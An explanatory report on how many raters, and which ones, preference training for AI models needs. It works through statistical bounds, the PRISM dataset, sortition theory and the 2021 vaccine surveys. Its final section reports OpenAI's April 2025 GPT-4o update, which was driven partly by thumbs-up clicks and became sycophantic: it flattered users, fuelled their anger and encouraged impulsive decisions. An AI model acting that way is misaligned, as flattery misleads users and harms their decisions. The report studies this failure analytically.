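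The formula also applies to groups of raters who work together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a workforce of 1,000 in clusters of 200, where workers share a vendor, a region and similar conditions. If ρ within a cluster is 0.1 and each person gives one answer, the 1,000 workers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The example is illustrative, but it shows why five large teams are a poor substitute for 1,000 people recruited separately. They also point out that the correlation only adds uncertainty. If stressful conditions push everyone's judgments in the same direction, the average shifts, and a larger effective sample does not correct it.

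Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't remove the limit. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93 on a benchmark called VerifyBench, so ten repeated ratings of an item by the same model provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, and increasing the number to a hundred would add almost nothing.

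### Small groups and close questions

A sample can give a good estimate of an average and still include nobody from a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 40 raters has about a 45% chance (0.98^40) of including none of its members. A sample needs 149 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Even if one of the 40 raters belongs to the group and makes 1,000 comparisons like everyone else, the developer learns little about the group. If ρ within the group is also 0.1, her comparisons carry about as much information as ten independent answers from its members, although the dataset appears to contain plenty of data about them. The developer also can't tell which of her preferences other members share. A random sample of 1,000 raters would include about 20 members, which is enough for a rough picture of the group.

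Close questions are also difficult for a small panel. In the earlier case, 52% of the population want the assistant to recommend asking for the money and 48% want the hint. If 40 random people vote once each, there is a 34% chance that more of them favour the hint and a 12% chance of a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, the panel gets the population's majority wrong about 40% of the time, which is only slightly better than a coin toss alone. Asking the same 40 people about a thousand other prompts does not make this vote more accurate.

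This matters less than it may seem if everybody cares equally, because the wrong answer then disappoints only 4% more people than the right one. Such errors do more damage when they repeat. If the 40 raters happen to like blunt advice more than the population does, they'll push the model towards bluntness on thousands of prompts.

### The PRISM dataset

The calculations so far concern imaginary populations, but PRISM lets us draw small panels from a large and varied group of real people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the crowdwork platform Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 scores to their responses.

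Participants first filled in a survey about themselves, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. Each was then asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. In each conversation the participant wrote an opening prompt, up to four models answered it, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model.

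About 300 participants came from the United States and about 300 from the United Kingdom, in samples meant to match each country's census by age, sex and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate country studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. The full sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

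In their first case study, the researchers tested whether traits such as age, sex, religion and region of birth predicted what people talked to models about. They sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics (the rest fitted none). About 11% of the links they tested between traits and topics were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did. Most links weren't significant, so identity doesn't determine topics, but it does influence them. When raters write their own prompts, a small sample can therefore miss the questions a group would ask as well as how it would rate the responses.

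Kirk and colleagues also found that people's preferences differed when they gave near-identical prompts. One set of these prompts, asking whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Differences in what people talked about therefore can't explain all the disagreement in PRISM.

### Ranking models with 100 people

In the second case study, the researchers ranked the 21 models by collective preference, using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. Their method counts how often people rated one model above another, treating very close scores as ties. It then calculates where a random walker would spend most time if it moved between models and tended towards the winners, so a model that beats other strong models gets a high score.

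To see how much the ranking depends on who takes part, they drew 100 participants at random and ranked the models again, repeating this 1,000 times. Samples of this size added a lot of noise, and collective preference was fairly evenly distributed among the ten best models. All the draws came from the same pool of participants, so selection bias doesn't explain the variation. A developer with one such sample would see only one ranking and might not realize that another 100 people could have produced a different one.

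The ranking also changed with geography and subject. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's palm-2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, llama-7b was seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b was seven places higher in Africa. It's hard to tell how much these shifts reflect real regional differences, because the regional groups are much smaller than the full sample and rankings from small groups are noisy. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite.

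The researchers then applied the same method to data from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in the Arena, and some open models, including zephyr-7b, did significantly better. The researchers checked this by resampling the data 1,000 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Arena visitors and PRISM participants may have different preferences, but their prompts also differed. Arena prompts include many coding and other practical tasks, while PRISM encouraged arguments about values and told the models to respond in 50 words or less. Refusals lowered a model's score and extra length raised it, although such features of the text explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. The comparison shows that two large datasets can rank the same models differently, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the people.

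### Letting a panel choose for everyone

The third case study most closely resembles the situation of a developer who asks a few people and serves many. Kirk and colleagues drew panels from the US sample, let each panel choose the model with the highest average rating among its members, and imposed that model on everybody. They measured the average rating people gave the chosen model and how often people had picked it as the best of the opening responses they saw. They repeated the exercise for the UK.

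Four kinds of panel were chosen at random, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Three other kinds had 100 members who were all male, all white, or all aged 45 and over. For each panel, the researchers calculated how well its choice suited the whole sample, people who were not male, people who were not white, and people under 45.

Larger random panels did better. For any given level of satisfaction, a larger panel appeared at least as likely as a smaller one to choose a model that reached it. The average participant rated 14 of the 21 models, so a panel of 10 supplies about seven people's opinions of each model, and a panel of 100 supplies about 67. If scores vary between people about as much as in PRISM-X, where the standard deviation was around 26 points, a model's average score has a typical error of 10 points with a panel of 10 and 3 points with a panel of 100. In PRISM-X, the best of the four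 models beat an off-the-shelf model by about 6 points, so a panel of 10 would often miss a difference of that size.

Restricted panels tended to produce worse results for the people they left out. When 100 men chose, the whole US sample did worse than when a random panel of 100 chose. When 100 white people chose, non-white people did worse. The researchers don't single out panels of people aged 45 and over as a clear example. Surprisingly, the white panels' choices were better on average for the US sample as a whole, including its non-white members, than those of random panels of the same size.

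Suppose 70% of a population belong to group 1, where 60% prefer model X to model Y, and 30% belong to group 2, where 40% do. Overall, 54% prefer X. A random panel of 100 people chooses X, the majority's preference, about 79% of the time. A panel of 100 drawn only from group 1 chooses X about 98% of the time, because opinion in that group is less evenly divided.

| Panel of 100 | Chance of choosing X | People who get the model they prefer, whole population | People who get the model they prefer, group 2 |
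|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79% | 52.3% | 44.2% |
| Group 1 only | 98% | 53.8% | 40.4% |

The biased panel serves group 2 clearly worse, but it serves the population slightly better because its selection bias happens to reduce the sampling error. This advantage would disappear with a panel of 1,000, since a random panel of that size would choose X more than 99% of the time. It is uncertain whether this explains the PRISM result, because the researchers didn't test the mechanism. But a developer who checks only average satisfaction could easily mistake a panel that excludes a group for a good one.

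The experiment has limits as a model of preference training. The "whole population" is itself a sample of about 300 crowdworkers, so a panel of 100 makes up about a third of the people whose opinions are used to judge its choice. This probably makes large panels look better than they would in a country of millions. The models date from 2023 and gave short answers in English, and people may disagree more or less about current ones. The most important limit is that the panels chose among 21 finished models, while a developer uses raters' answers to create a new one. *PRISM-X* did train models on PRISM, and participants preferred these to the off-the-shelf model. But the training used data pooled across participants, so it doesn't show what would have happened with a smaller sample.

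Even a perfect sample would have left many people with a model they didn't like best. The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared alongside three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people who saw it still preferred one of the other three. If they had compared it with all 20 rivals at once, its share could only have been lower.

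## How large a random sample must be for a collective decision

Training requires a larger sample than estimating how much people like a single policy, because training searches through a vast number of policies and tends to pick one that the sampled people rate higher than the population would.

Suppose exactly half the population likes each of a developer's candidate policies. The developer asks 100 randomly chosen people about every candidate and keeps the one with the highest approval. The sample's approval figure for any one candidate is typically off by 5 percentage points, but the winner is usually a candidate whose approval the sample overestimated by a large margin. If people's opinions of different candidates are unrelated, the best of 20 will have about 59% approval in the sample, and the best of 1,000 about 66%, even though only half the population likes either one. The developer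 could discover this by asking 100 new people about the winner, since their answers played no part in choosing it.

### From one policy to many

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the error for a policy that the developer fixed before anybody answered. If n randomly drawn people each give the policy a value between 0 and 1, then

Pr(the sample average is off by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

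To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to ask ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) people. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, that comes to 18,445. (The usual approximation for yes-or-no questions gives about 9,600, because Hoeffding's inequality errs on the side of caution.)

The formula doesn't include the size of the population. Chance error depends on how much people's answers vary and how many people answer, so adding a billion people with the same mix of opinions to the population doesn't change it. A random sample of 18,445 people is therefore enough for a country or the whole world. In a small population, the error is slightly smaller because the sample makes up a noticeable share of the population.

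With K candidates, the chance that at least one average is off by ε is at most K times the chance for a single candidate. The required number of people becomes ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²), which is about 53,000 for a thousand candidates and 87,500 for a million. Going from one candidate to a million therefore multiplies the required sample size by less than five. By the 2Δ limit, the candidate that wins on the sample is then within 0.02 of the best for the population.

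A language model's weights vary almost continuously, so there are too many candidates to list. The required sample size then depends on how many different patterns of answers the candidates can produce. For yes-or-no questions, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this as the size of the largest set of questions on which the candidates can produce every possible combination of answers.

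An assistant could have a single dial that sets how risky a request must be before the assistant refuses it. Among the dial's infinitely many positions, some make the assistant refuse a given request and others make it answer. But for two requests of different risk, no position makes the assistant refuse the safer one and answer the riskier one, so the VC dimension is 1. If the developer could instead decide separately on each of 500 kinds of request, the VC dimension would be 500. A set of candidates with a high VC dimension can fit almost any data, including the accidents of a particular sample.

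### Qiu's bound for yes-or-no questions

Qiu applies this idea to collective decisions. In his framework, each item in the sample is one person's answer to one question, and a candidate's score is the share of answers it matches. The population score averages over everybody and over all questions, giving more weight to the more important ones. Let v be the VC dimension of the candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two scores of every candidate differ by no more than ε, provided that the number of answers is at least

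(c / ε²) × v × (log v + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

The theorem leaves the constant c unspecified, so the formula shows how the required sample size grows but doesn't give an actual number of people. Halving ε roughly quadruples the sample size. If ε and δ are both 0.05, raising v from 10 to 1,000 multiplies it by about 156.

The proof must handle disagreement because the classic theory assumes that each question has a right answer. Qiu replaces each question with two copies, one whose right answer is "yes" and one whose right answer is "no". If 60% of people say yes to a question, the "yes" copy comes up 60% of the time and the "no" copy 40%. A candidate must answer both copies the same way, so it can match at most 60% of the answers. The copies don't increase the VC dimension, so the classic result applies.

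What Qiu calls majority vote selects the candidate policy that matches the most answers in the sample. A corollary shows that, given enough answers, the winner's population score is within 2ε of the best candidate's. The winner can still go against the majority on a particular question. Suppose every available policy is either blunt on both medical and legal questions or cautious on both. If 60% of people want blunt medical advice, 70% want cautious legal advice, and both subjects are equally common, the blunt policy matches 45% of answers and the cautious one 55%. The vote selects the cautious policy, although most people want blunt medical advice. The guarantee compares the winner only with other available policies.

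The bound is of little practical use for a large language model. A neural network's VC dimension generally rises with its number of weights, so a model with billions of weights would need far more judgments than any developer collects. But the bound covers the worst case, and trained models often do much better. The InstructGPT reward models, for example, lost only about three points of accuracy on raters they had not learned from. Part of the reason may be that, as Qiu notes, the tendencies a model acquires in pretraining limit what alignment training can produce. The candidates that training can reach may therefore be far less varied than the number of weights implies, but Qiu doesn't estimate by how much.

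With three or more options, some problems remain however large the sample is. Suppose a third of the population ranks three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Qiu proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a famous result about such conflicts in voting. No rule that works from a sample can do all of the following for every population:

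- respect preferences that everybody shares
- rank two options without regard to what people think of a third
- settle on one ranking of two options, given enough answers, whenever the population isn't evenly split between them

A second theorem extends this to some cases where the available policies link different questions. Rules that award points can still come within 2ε of the best possible score for the population, but none of them can satisfy all three conditions.

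### When the same people answer many questions

Qiu's theorem treats each answer as an independent random draw of a person and a question. Real datasets reuse raters, so using the number of comparisons as the sample size in the formula overstates how well they represent the population.

A more cautious calculation uses the number of raters as the sample size. If each rater answers randomly chosen questions, the share of her answers that a fixed policy matches is a number between 0 and 1. These shares are independent across raters, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. For 40 randomly drawn raters, it guarantees an error of at most 21 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many comparisons each of them makes. Treating their 40,000 comparisons as independent would suggest an error of at most 0.7 points. The actual error is usually in between, because the cautious figure allows for each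 rater's answers being perfectly correlated with one another. The 3,603 raters behind the Community Alignment dataset would bring the guarantee down to 2.3 points if they were a random sample of the target population.

Those figures are for one fixed policy. If the developer uses the same 40 raters to choose among 1,000 policies, the guaranteed margin widens to 36 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

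Reusing questions has a similar effect. If everyone judges the same 50 prompts, asking more people reveals more precisely what the population wants on those prompts, but not on others.

### Panels that decide for a population

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to decide or advise on behalf of everyone else. The theory of this kind of selection, called sortition, offers another way to determine how large a sample must be. It measures how much worse off the population is when a panel decides for it, instead of counting matched answers.

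Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, place people and options as points in a space. The distance from a person to an option stands for how much that person dislikes it. Distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A panel of k people, drawn from a population of n, picks the option with the smallest total distance to its members. The metric distortion of a lottery is the largest possible value, over all arrangements of people and options, of

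(expected total distance from everyone to the panel's choice) / (total distance from everyone to the best option)

The loss from using a panel can be measured by dividing the total distance between everyone and the panel's choice by the total for the best option. A ratio of 1 means that nothing is lost. In an example with ten people and three options, the options have total distances of 39, 49 and 101. One unlucky panel of two people picks the option with a total of 101, which gives a ratio of 2.59. The average ratio over all panels of two is 1.66.

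When a fixed rule chooses a panel of k people from a much larger population of n, the distortion can be almost 5. With any lottery that gives everyone the same chance of a seat, the distortion is at most 3 − 2k/n, which is below 3 even for a panel of one person. For the proof, let b be the best option for the population and a the panel's choice.

- The panel's members are in total at least as close to a as to b, or they would have picked b.
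- By the triangle inequality, the distance between a and b is then at most twice the members' average distance from b.
- For each person outside the panel, a can be farther away than b by at most this amount.
- Because the lottery is fair, the members' average distance from b equals, on average, the population's.

The n − k people outside the panel thus add at most 2(n − k)/n times the best total, and 1 + 2(n − k)/n = 3 − 2k/n.

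When the number of options is unlimited, no lottery can guarantee a better result. In the worst case, every possible panel has its own option, which suits that panel's members slightly better than b does and suits everybody else much worse. This is another case of overfitting, because there are so many options that every sample has one that fits it.

If there are only m options, the panel can do much better. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a uniformly random panel has a distortion of at most 1 + ε once its size reaches a constant times (1/ε²) × ln(m/ε). As with Hoeffding's inequality, the required size doesn't depend on the population's size and grows only logarithmically with the number of options. For a distortion of 1.1, the constants in the proof give a panel of about 12,800 people for 20 options and 26,400 for a million options.

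These sizes are sufficient, but a panel may not need to be that large. The paper also proves that panels below a certain size must fail in some cases, and this lower limit grows in almost the same way as the upper one. The theorems therefore establish how the necessary size grows, but leave the size itself uncertain. With ten million options and a permitted loss of one-thirtieth, the lower limit rules out panels of up to 50 people, while the upper limit is about 276,000, more than five thousand times as many.

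Small panels did well on real data. Caragiannis and colleagues took 32,561 people from a 1994 US survey and 2,498 from an Austrian one, and used attributes such as sex and education to calculate the distances between them. Every person also served as an option, so the task was to find the most central person. With panels of 1 to 40 people, average distortion fell quickly towards 1 in both datasets, and faster in the Austrian one, which had fewer options. The result is encouraging, but the experiment assumed that people with similar attributes want similar things, and it didn't use anyone's opinion of an actual decision.

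### Unlucky panels

Random selection can work well on average and still produce a panel that makes a very bad decision. Suppose 100 people in a population of a million want option A and everyone else wants option B. A lottery for 100 seats could in principle pick exactly those 100 people. They would choose A, which denies 9,999 times as many people their preferred option as B would.

Caragiannis and colleagues examine a lottery, Fair Greedy Capture, that prevents this. To fill k seats, it grows a circle around every person at the same speed until one circle contains at least a k-th of the population. It then draws one panel member at random from that group and repeats the process with everyone outside it. Everyone has the same chance of a seat, and every large group of similar people gets a representative. With three or more seats, no panel it can produce has a distortion above 127. This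 bound is too loose for planning, but it doesn't grow with the population, as the bound for a plain lottery does. The method also requires knowing everyone's views, or at least attributes that predict them.

For a plain lottery, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, calculate how rare such bad luck is. Let D be the population's average distance from its best option. For any T greater than 2, the panel's choice lies within T × D of the best option with probability at least 1 − δ if the panel has

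2 × log(1/δ) / log(T² / (4(T − 1))) members

With T = 4, a sample of 21 people is enough for 95% confidence and 49 for 99.9%, regardless of the size of the population or the number of options. A sample this small is enough to avoid a disaster, but the guarantee is weak, since an option 4 × D from the best one can still leave people five times as dissatisfied on average as the best one would. Lowering T to 2.1 takes 2,640 people, and at T = 2 the guarantee fails because the population may be evenly divided. If half the people stand at each of two opposite positions and these are the only options, both are equally good, yet they lie 2 × D apart.

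### Decisions with several adjustable parts

Many decisions aren't a choice from a list. Brustle and colleagues also study how to divide a budget among m projects, where each person's dissatisfaction lies between 0 and 1 and changes gradually with the amounts. If a random panel picks the division that suits its members best, the population's expected dissatisfaction is within ε of the minimum once the panel's size reaches a constant times

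(m / ε²) × log(1/ε)

The proof uses about (1/ε)^m test budgets, chosen so that every possible budget is close to one of them. If the panel's average is accurate for all the test budgets, it is nearly accurate for every budget. The required panel size grows with the logarithm of the number of test budgets, which is about m × log(1/ε), so the panel must grow in proportion to the number of projects, m.

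The sample can't be much smaller than this. Brustle and colleagues construct populations in which the projects come in pairs, each person cares about a single project, and the two projects in a pair have almost equally many supporters. A panel has to detect a narrow majority in every pair, but each member provides information about only one pair, so the required size is at least proportional to m/ε².

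By rough analogy, an assistant with ten adjustable traits, such as bluntness, response length and readiness to refuse, would need a sample about ten times as large as an assistant with one. That is far fewer people than the number of weights in the model would suggest. This holds only if the traits capture what people care about and satisfaction changes gradually with each trait.

Even if the panel's choice falls short of the best for its own members by up to τ, the population's expected loss is at most τ + ε. Brustle and colleagues also consider a fairness condition called the core, under which no group could use its proportional share of the budget to make all its members better off. If a panel of similar size makes a decision that meets this condition among its own members, that decision very probably comes close to meeting it for the whole population.

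These results assume that everyone the lottery picks takes part, and that the panel knows how much each member dislikes each option. Preference training has to infer the strength of these dislikes from people's choices, which causes further losses.

### The claim that global representation takes millions of samples

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) put the requirement far higher in the abstract of *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*. They write that true global representation requires 10⁷ to 10⁸ samples, while developers collect 10³ to 10⁴. They argue that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse values, remain computationally feasible, and be robust to manipulation and changing circumstances, and call this the "Alignment Trilemma".

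The larger figure appears only in the abstract, and the paper doesn't derive it. Nor does it follow from the paper's own definition of representativeness, which requires only one average to be accurate to within ε. For ε = 0.01, the threshold in the abstract, 18,445 random people meet that requirement if valuations lie between 0 and 1. Reaching the tens of millions takes extra demands:

| What the developer wants within 0.01, with 95% confidence | Random people needed |
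|---|---|
| The average for one fixed policy | 18,445 |
| The averages for a million policies, all judged by the same people | 87,500 |
| The average for one policy in each of 200 groups | 9 million |
| The average for one policy in each of 1,024 contexts, with different people for each | 54 million |

Someone could reasonably want to sample each country separately, as in the third row, because a model that suits humanity on average may suit a particular country badly. This goal is stricter than the one Sahoo and colleagues define. Allowing an error of 0.05 instead of 0.01 greatly reduces the sample needed, to about 360,000 people for the 200 groups.

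The paper's formal claims depend mostly on the number of contexts. Its main bound on computation grows as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions that describe a context. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 contexts, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. The last row of the table shows how much data this would require if nothing learned in one context applied to another. But a reward model is designed to generalize from one prompt to the next. It may do so badly, but to establish an exponential data requirement, the paper would have to prove that it must fail, and it doesn't. The bound also counts computing operations, not human judgments, and has n in the denominator. Elsewhere the paper uses n for the size of the population. If n has the same meaning here, the bound would fall as the population grew, contrary to the paper's argument.

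Robustness is the remaining demand. Sahoo and colleagues state that representing everyone under every disturbance takes a number of samples at least proportional to

(number of disturbances) × (number of people in the population) / ε²

The claim comes without a proof, and it is false for a single average. With one disturbance, eight billion people and ε = 0.01, the claim would require on the order of 10,000 answers from every person on Earth, even though asking each person once would give the exact average.

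Checking robustness can still require many people. The paper's definition allows a policy to fail in a share δ of randomly drawn scenarios, and δ is below 0.001 in the abstract. To be 95% confident that fewer than one scenario in 1,000 fails, a developer has to test 2,995 random scenarios without seeing a failure. Asking 18,445 new people about each would take about 55 million people, which is within the abstract's range. But this design is wasteful, and the figure applies to one particular test. Testing a policy that clears the minimum standard by a wide margin takes far fewer people per scenario.

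The abstract uses the word "prove" for the result, but the limitations section more accurately describes "complexity sketches" that rely on worst-case reasoning and may overstate the resources required. The paper also uses m inconsistently, for the number of preference pairs in one place and the number of raters in another. InstructGPT had about 40 raters and at least 198,000 pairs, so neither count falls between 10³ and 10⁴.

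Sahoo and colleagues' stronger objection is that raters come mostly from Western, educated and rich populations. This is selection bias, and even 10⁸ judgments from the same pool would not reduce it. All the guarantees for small samples require a random sample from the target population, which developers rarely have.

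## How raters are selected and the bias that results

Developers usually find raters by advertising a task, accepting some applicants, and keeping those whose work they find satisfactory. Each step can favour people with particular preferences.

### From population to dataset

A person's preferences enter a dataset only if she has access to the platform, understands the language of the task and finds the pay worth her time. She must then pass any test the developer sets and stay in the job. The more comparisons she makes, the more her preferences count.

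A filter isn't harmful just because it is strict. If only one person in a thousand gets through, but people who prefer response A get through as often as people who prefer response B, the mix of opinions stays the same. Bias arises when the two groups have different chances of passing:

odds of A after the filter = odds of A before it × (chance of passing for those who prefer A / chance for those who prefer B)

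In the example of the friend who owes $200, 52% of the population prefer asking for the money (A) and 48% prefer dropping a hint (B). Suppose each filter passes 45% of those who prefer A and 50% of those who prefer B. A single filter lowers A's share from 52% to 49%, which reverses the majority. The effect compounds, so six such filters lower it to 37%, although none of them would look alarming alone. Filters can also favor different answers and partly cancel out, but a developer who sees only the finished dataset cannot tell whether they did.

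Language is the easiest filter to spot, since projects such as PRISM and OpenAI's 2025 survey openly required English. Willingness is harder to observe, but it can matter. The pools of speakers that researchers found on Prolific differed in education, and education is associated with different judgments of harm. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 US participants on Prolific to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Participants who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ratings, while those who used social media heavily or had experienced more abuse online gave higher ones. If the same pattern holds in the general public, ratings from a pool with too many graduates will underestimate how harmful the public finds these prompts. The effect may be modest, since personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. But most of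 the total variation came from the prompts, which ranged from harmless to dangerous.

Developers control screening most directly of all the filters. OpenAI, for example, chose its InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. But even when nobody is excluded, differences in workload can bias a dataset. In the earlier team of 40, ten fast workers make 3,100 comparisons each and the other 30 make 300 each. If 21 of the 40 prefer blunt advice, but only four of those 21 are fast workers, then 52.5% of the raters prefer blunt advice but they make only about 44% of the comparisons.

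Outsiders can judge these filters only if developers describe them. OpenAI described the ones for its 2025 survey, at least in outline. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT, refers only to "reward signals from a variety of sources". It does not give the number of people behind those signals or explain how OpenAI selected them.

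### Meng's formula for the error

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the error that selection causes. The formula uses two numbers for each person in the population. G is the person's answer, 1 if they prefer A and 0 if they prefer B. R is 1 if the dataset contains their answer and 0 if it doesn't. The average of R is f, the fraction of the population in the dataset.

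- The dataset's average answer is (average of R × G) / f. The average runs over the whole population, but people outside the dataset contribute zero to it.
- Subtracting the population's average answer gives an error of [(average of R × G) − f × (average of G)] / f.
- The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G. It equals c × (standard deviation of R) × σ, where c is the correlation between taking part and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers.
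- Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f leaves √((1 − f)/f).

The result is

error = c × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This is pure algebra, so it holds however people came to be in the dataset. It does require that the recorded answers are accurate.

Now take one million volunteers from a population of 200 million that is evenly split between A and B, and let c be 0.005. Then f is also 0.005, the square root is 14.1 and σ is 0.5, so the dataset is off by 3.5 percentage points. A random sample of k people typically has an error of σ/√k. Setting the two errors equal gives

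k = f / ((1 − f) × c²)

which is 201. The million volunteers are worth about 200 randomly chosen people.

In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that about 54 of every 10,000 people who prefer A will volunteer, compared with 46 of every 10,000 who prefer B. An advertisement that appeals slightly more to one group could plausibly produce that difference. Under random sampling, the correlation c would typically be about 0.00007, some 70 times smaller.

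The developer would also be far too confident. For a million answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.1 points, but the actual error is about 36 times as large. Meng calls this problem, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate, the big data paradox.

Recruiting more volunteers shrinks √((1 − f)/f) because f grows, but this reduces the error only if c stays the same. If a second advertising campaign doubles the participation of both groups, there are now two million volunteers, but 53.5% of them still prefer A, so the error hasn't changed. The correlation c has risen to 0.007, which cancels the benefit of the larger dataset.

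Preference datasets usually include a tiny fraction of the target population, so even smaller correlations can cause large errors. If a billion people are evenly split on a question and a dataset contains 3,603 of them, the number who supplied the Community Alignment comparisons, a correlation of 0.0004 is enough for an error of 10 percentage points. On that question, the dataset would be about as accurate as a random sample of 25 people.

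The worked example's value of 0.005 has some basis in real data. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election and intending to vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters.

Meng could estimate the correlation because the election results later showed how people had voted. A developer can't estimate it from a dataset alone, because everyone in the dataset took part and there is nobody to compare them with. There are no election results for preferences such as how blunt an assistant should be, so the developer needs a separate random sample to measure the bias. That sample can be fairly small. With 1,000 random people, the typical error would be 1.6 points, less than half the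 error from the million volunteers.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

COVID-19 vaccination records provided another rare chance to check large surveys against the truth. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three online surveys of US adults with the number of first doses recorded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

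| Survey | How it recruited people | Responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations to active Facebook users | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to households | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | A standing panel recruited by mail from random addresses | About 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

According to Harvard (2021), whose researchers took part in the study, the Facebook survey put vaccination at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, an error about as large as a random sample of nine people would typically produce. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April a week of the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The smallest survey had the most realistic margin of error, which included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The two large surveys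 had much narrower margins, which almost never included it.

Education partly explains this. People with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of US adults but only 14% of the Household Pulse respondents in late March. Of those respondents, 39% were vaccinated, compared with 67% of respondents with postgraduate degrees. The Census Bureau gave underrepresented groups more weight to correct for education and race, but its estimate was still more than 10 percentage points too high in late May. This suggests that even among people of the same race and education, those who answered were more likely to be vaccinated than those who didn't. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political views and living in a rural area played a role, but neither large survey recorded political views.

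Internet access also affected the estimates. Ipsos supplied tablets and internet access to panel members who had no connection at home. In one March wave, only 21 of 995 respondents belonged to this group, but leaving them out would have raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point. This effect is far too small to explain the errors of the larger surveys.

Axios–Ipsos also lost many people to refusal, but at a later stage. It recruited from random addresses, and about half of the panel members invited to a given wave responded. Facebook recruited from its own active users, so people who didn't use Facebook couldn't be asked. Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure.

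Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two members of the research group behind the Facebook survey, objected to this analysis in *Big data, big problems*. They argue that the survey served its purpose well, and that Meng's framework applies only to estimating a population's average and does not account for measurement error. The first point matters for preference training because a developer mostly wants to know which of two responses is better, and an error that raises both scores equally does not change which one scores higher.

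Still, comparisons between vaccination rates were also unreliable. The Facebook survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. In March its ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the CDC's, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation rose to 0.78 in May. Some of the disagreement may be due to late reports missing from the CDC's state figures. The risk of misleading comparisons is probably greater for preference data, because a trait such as a taste for blunt advice directly affects which response a rater prefers.

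Some of the 17-point error may come from measurement rather than selection. Bradley and colleagues calculated the correlation from the total error, so it includes any errors in people's answers. The surveys also differed in wording. Axios–Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the options. But the two large surveys asked almost the same simple question, and it's hard to see how misreporting alone could have produced their errors of 14 and 17 points.

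### Feedback from users who choose to give it

A chatbot company can collect judgments from its own users for almost nothing by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. This removes some of the filters that separate crowdworkers from users but adds a strong one, because users choose when to click.

OpenAI used such clicks in its update of 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

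The GPT-4o update was meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback, and it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, since that feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

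These judgments are credible because they come from people who could inspect the training, but OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the click signal. A model trained partly on clicks became sycophantic, and OpenAI considers the clicks a likely contributor, but how much they contributed is unknown.

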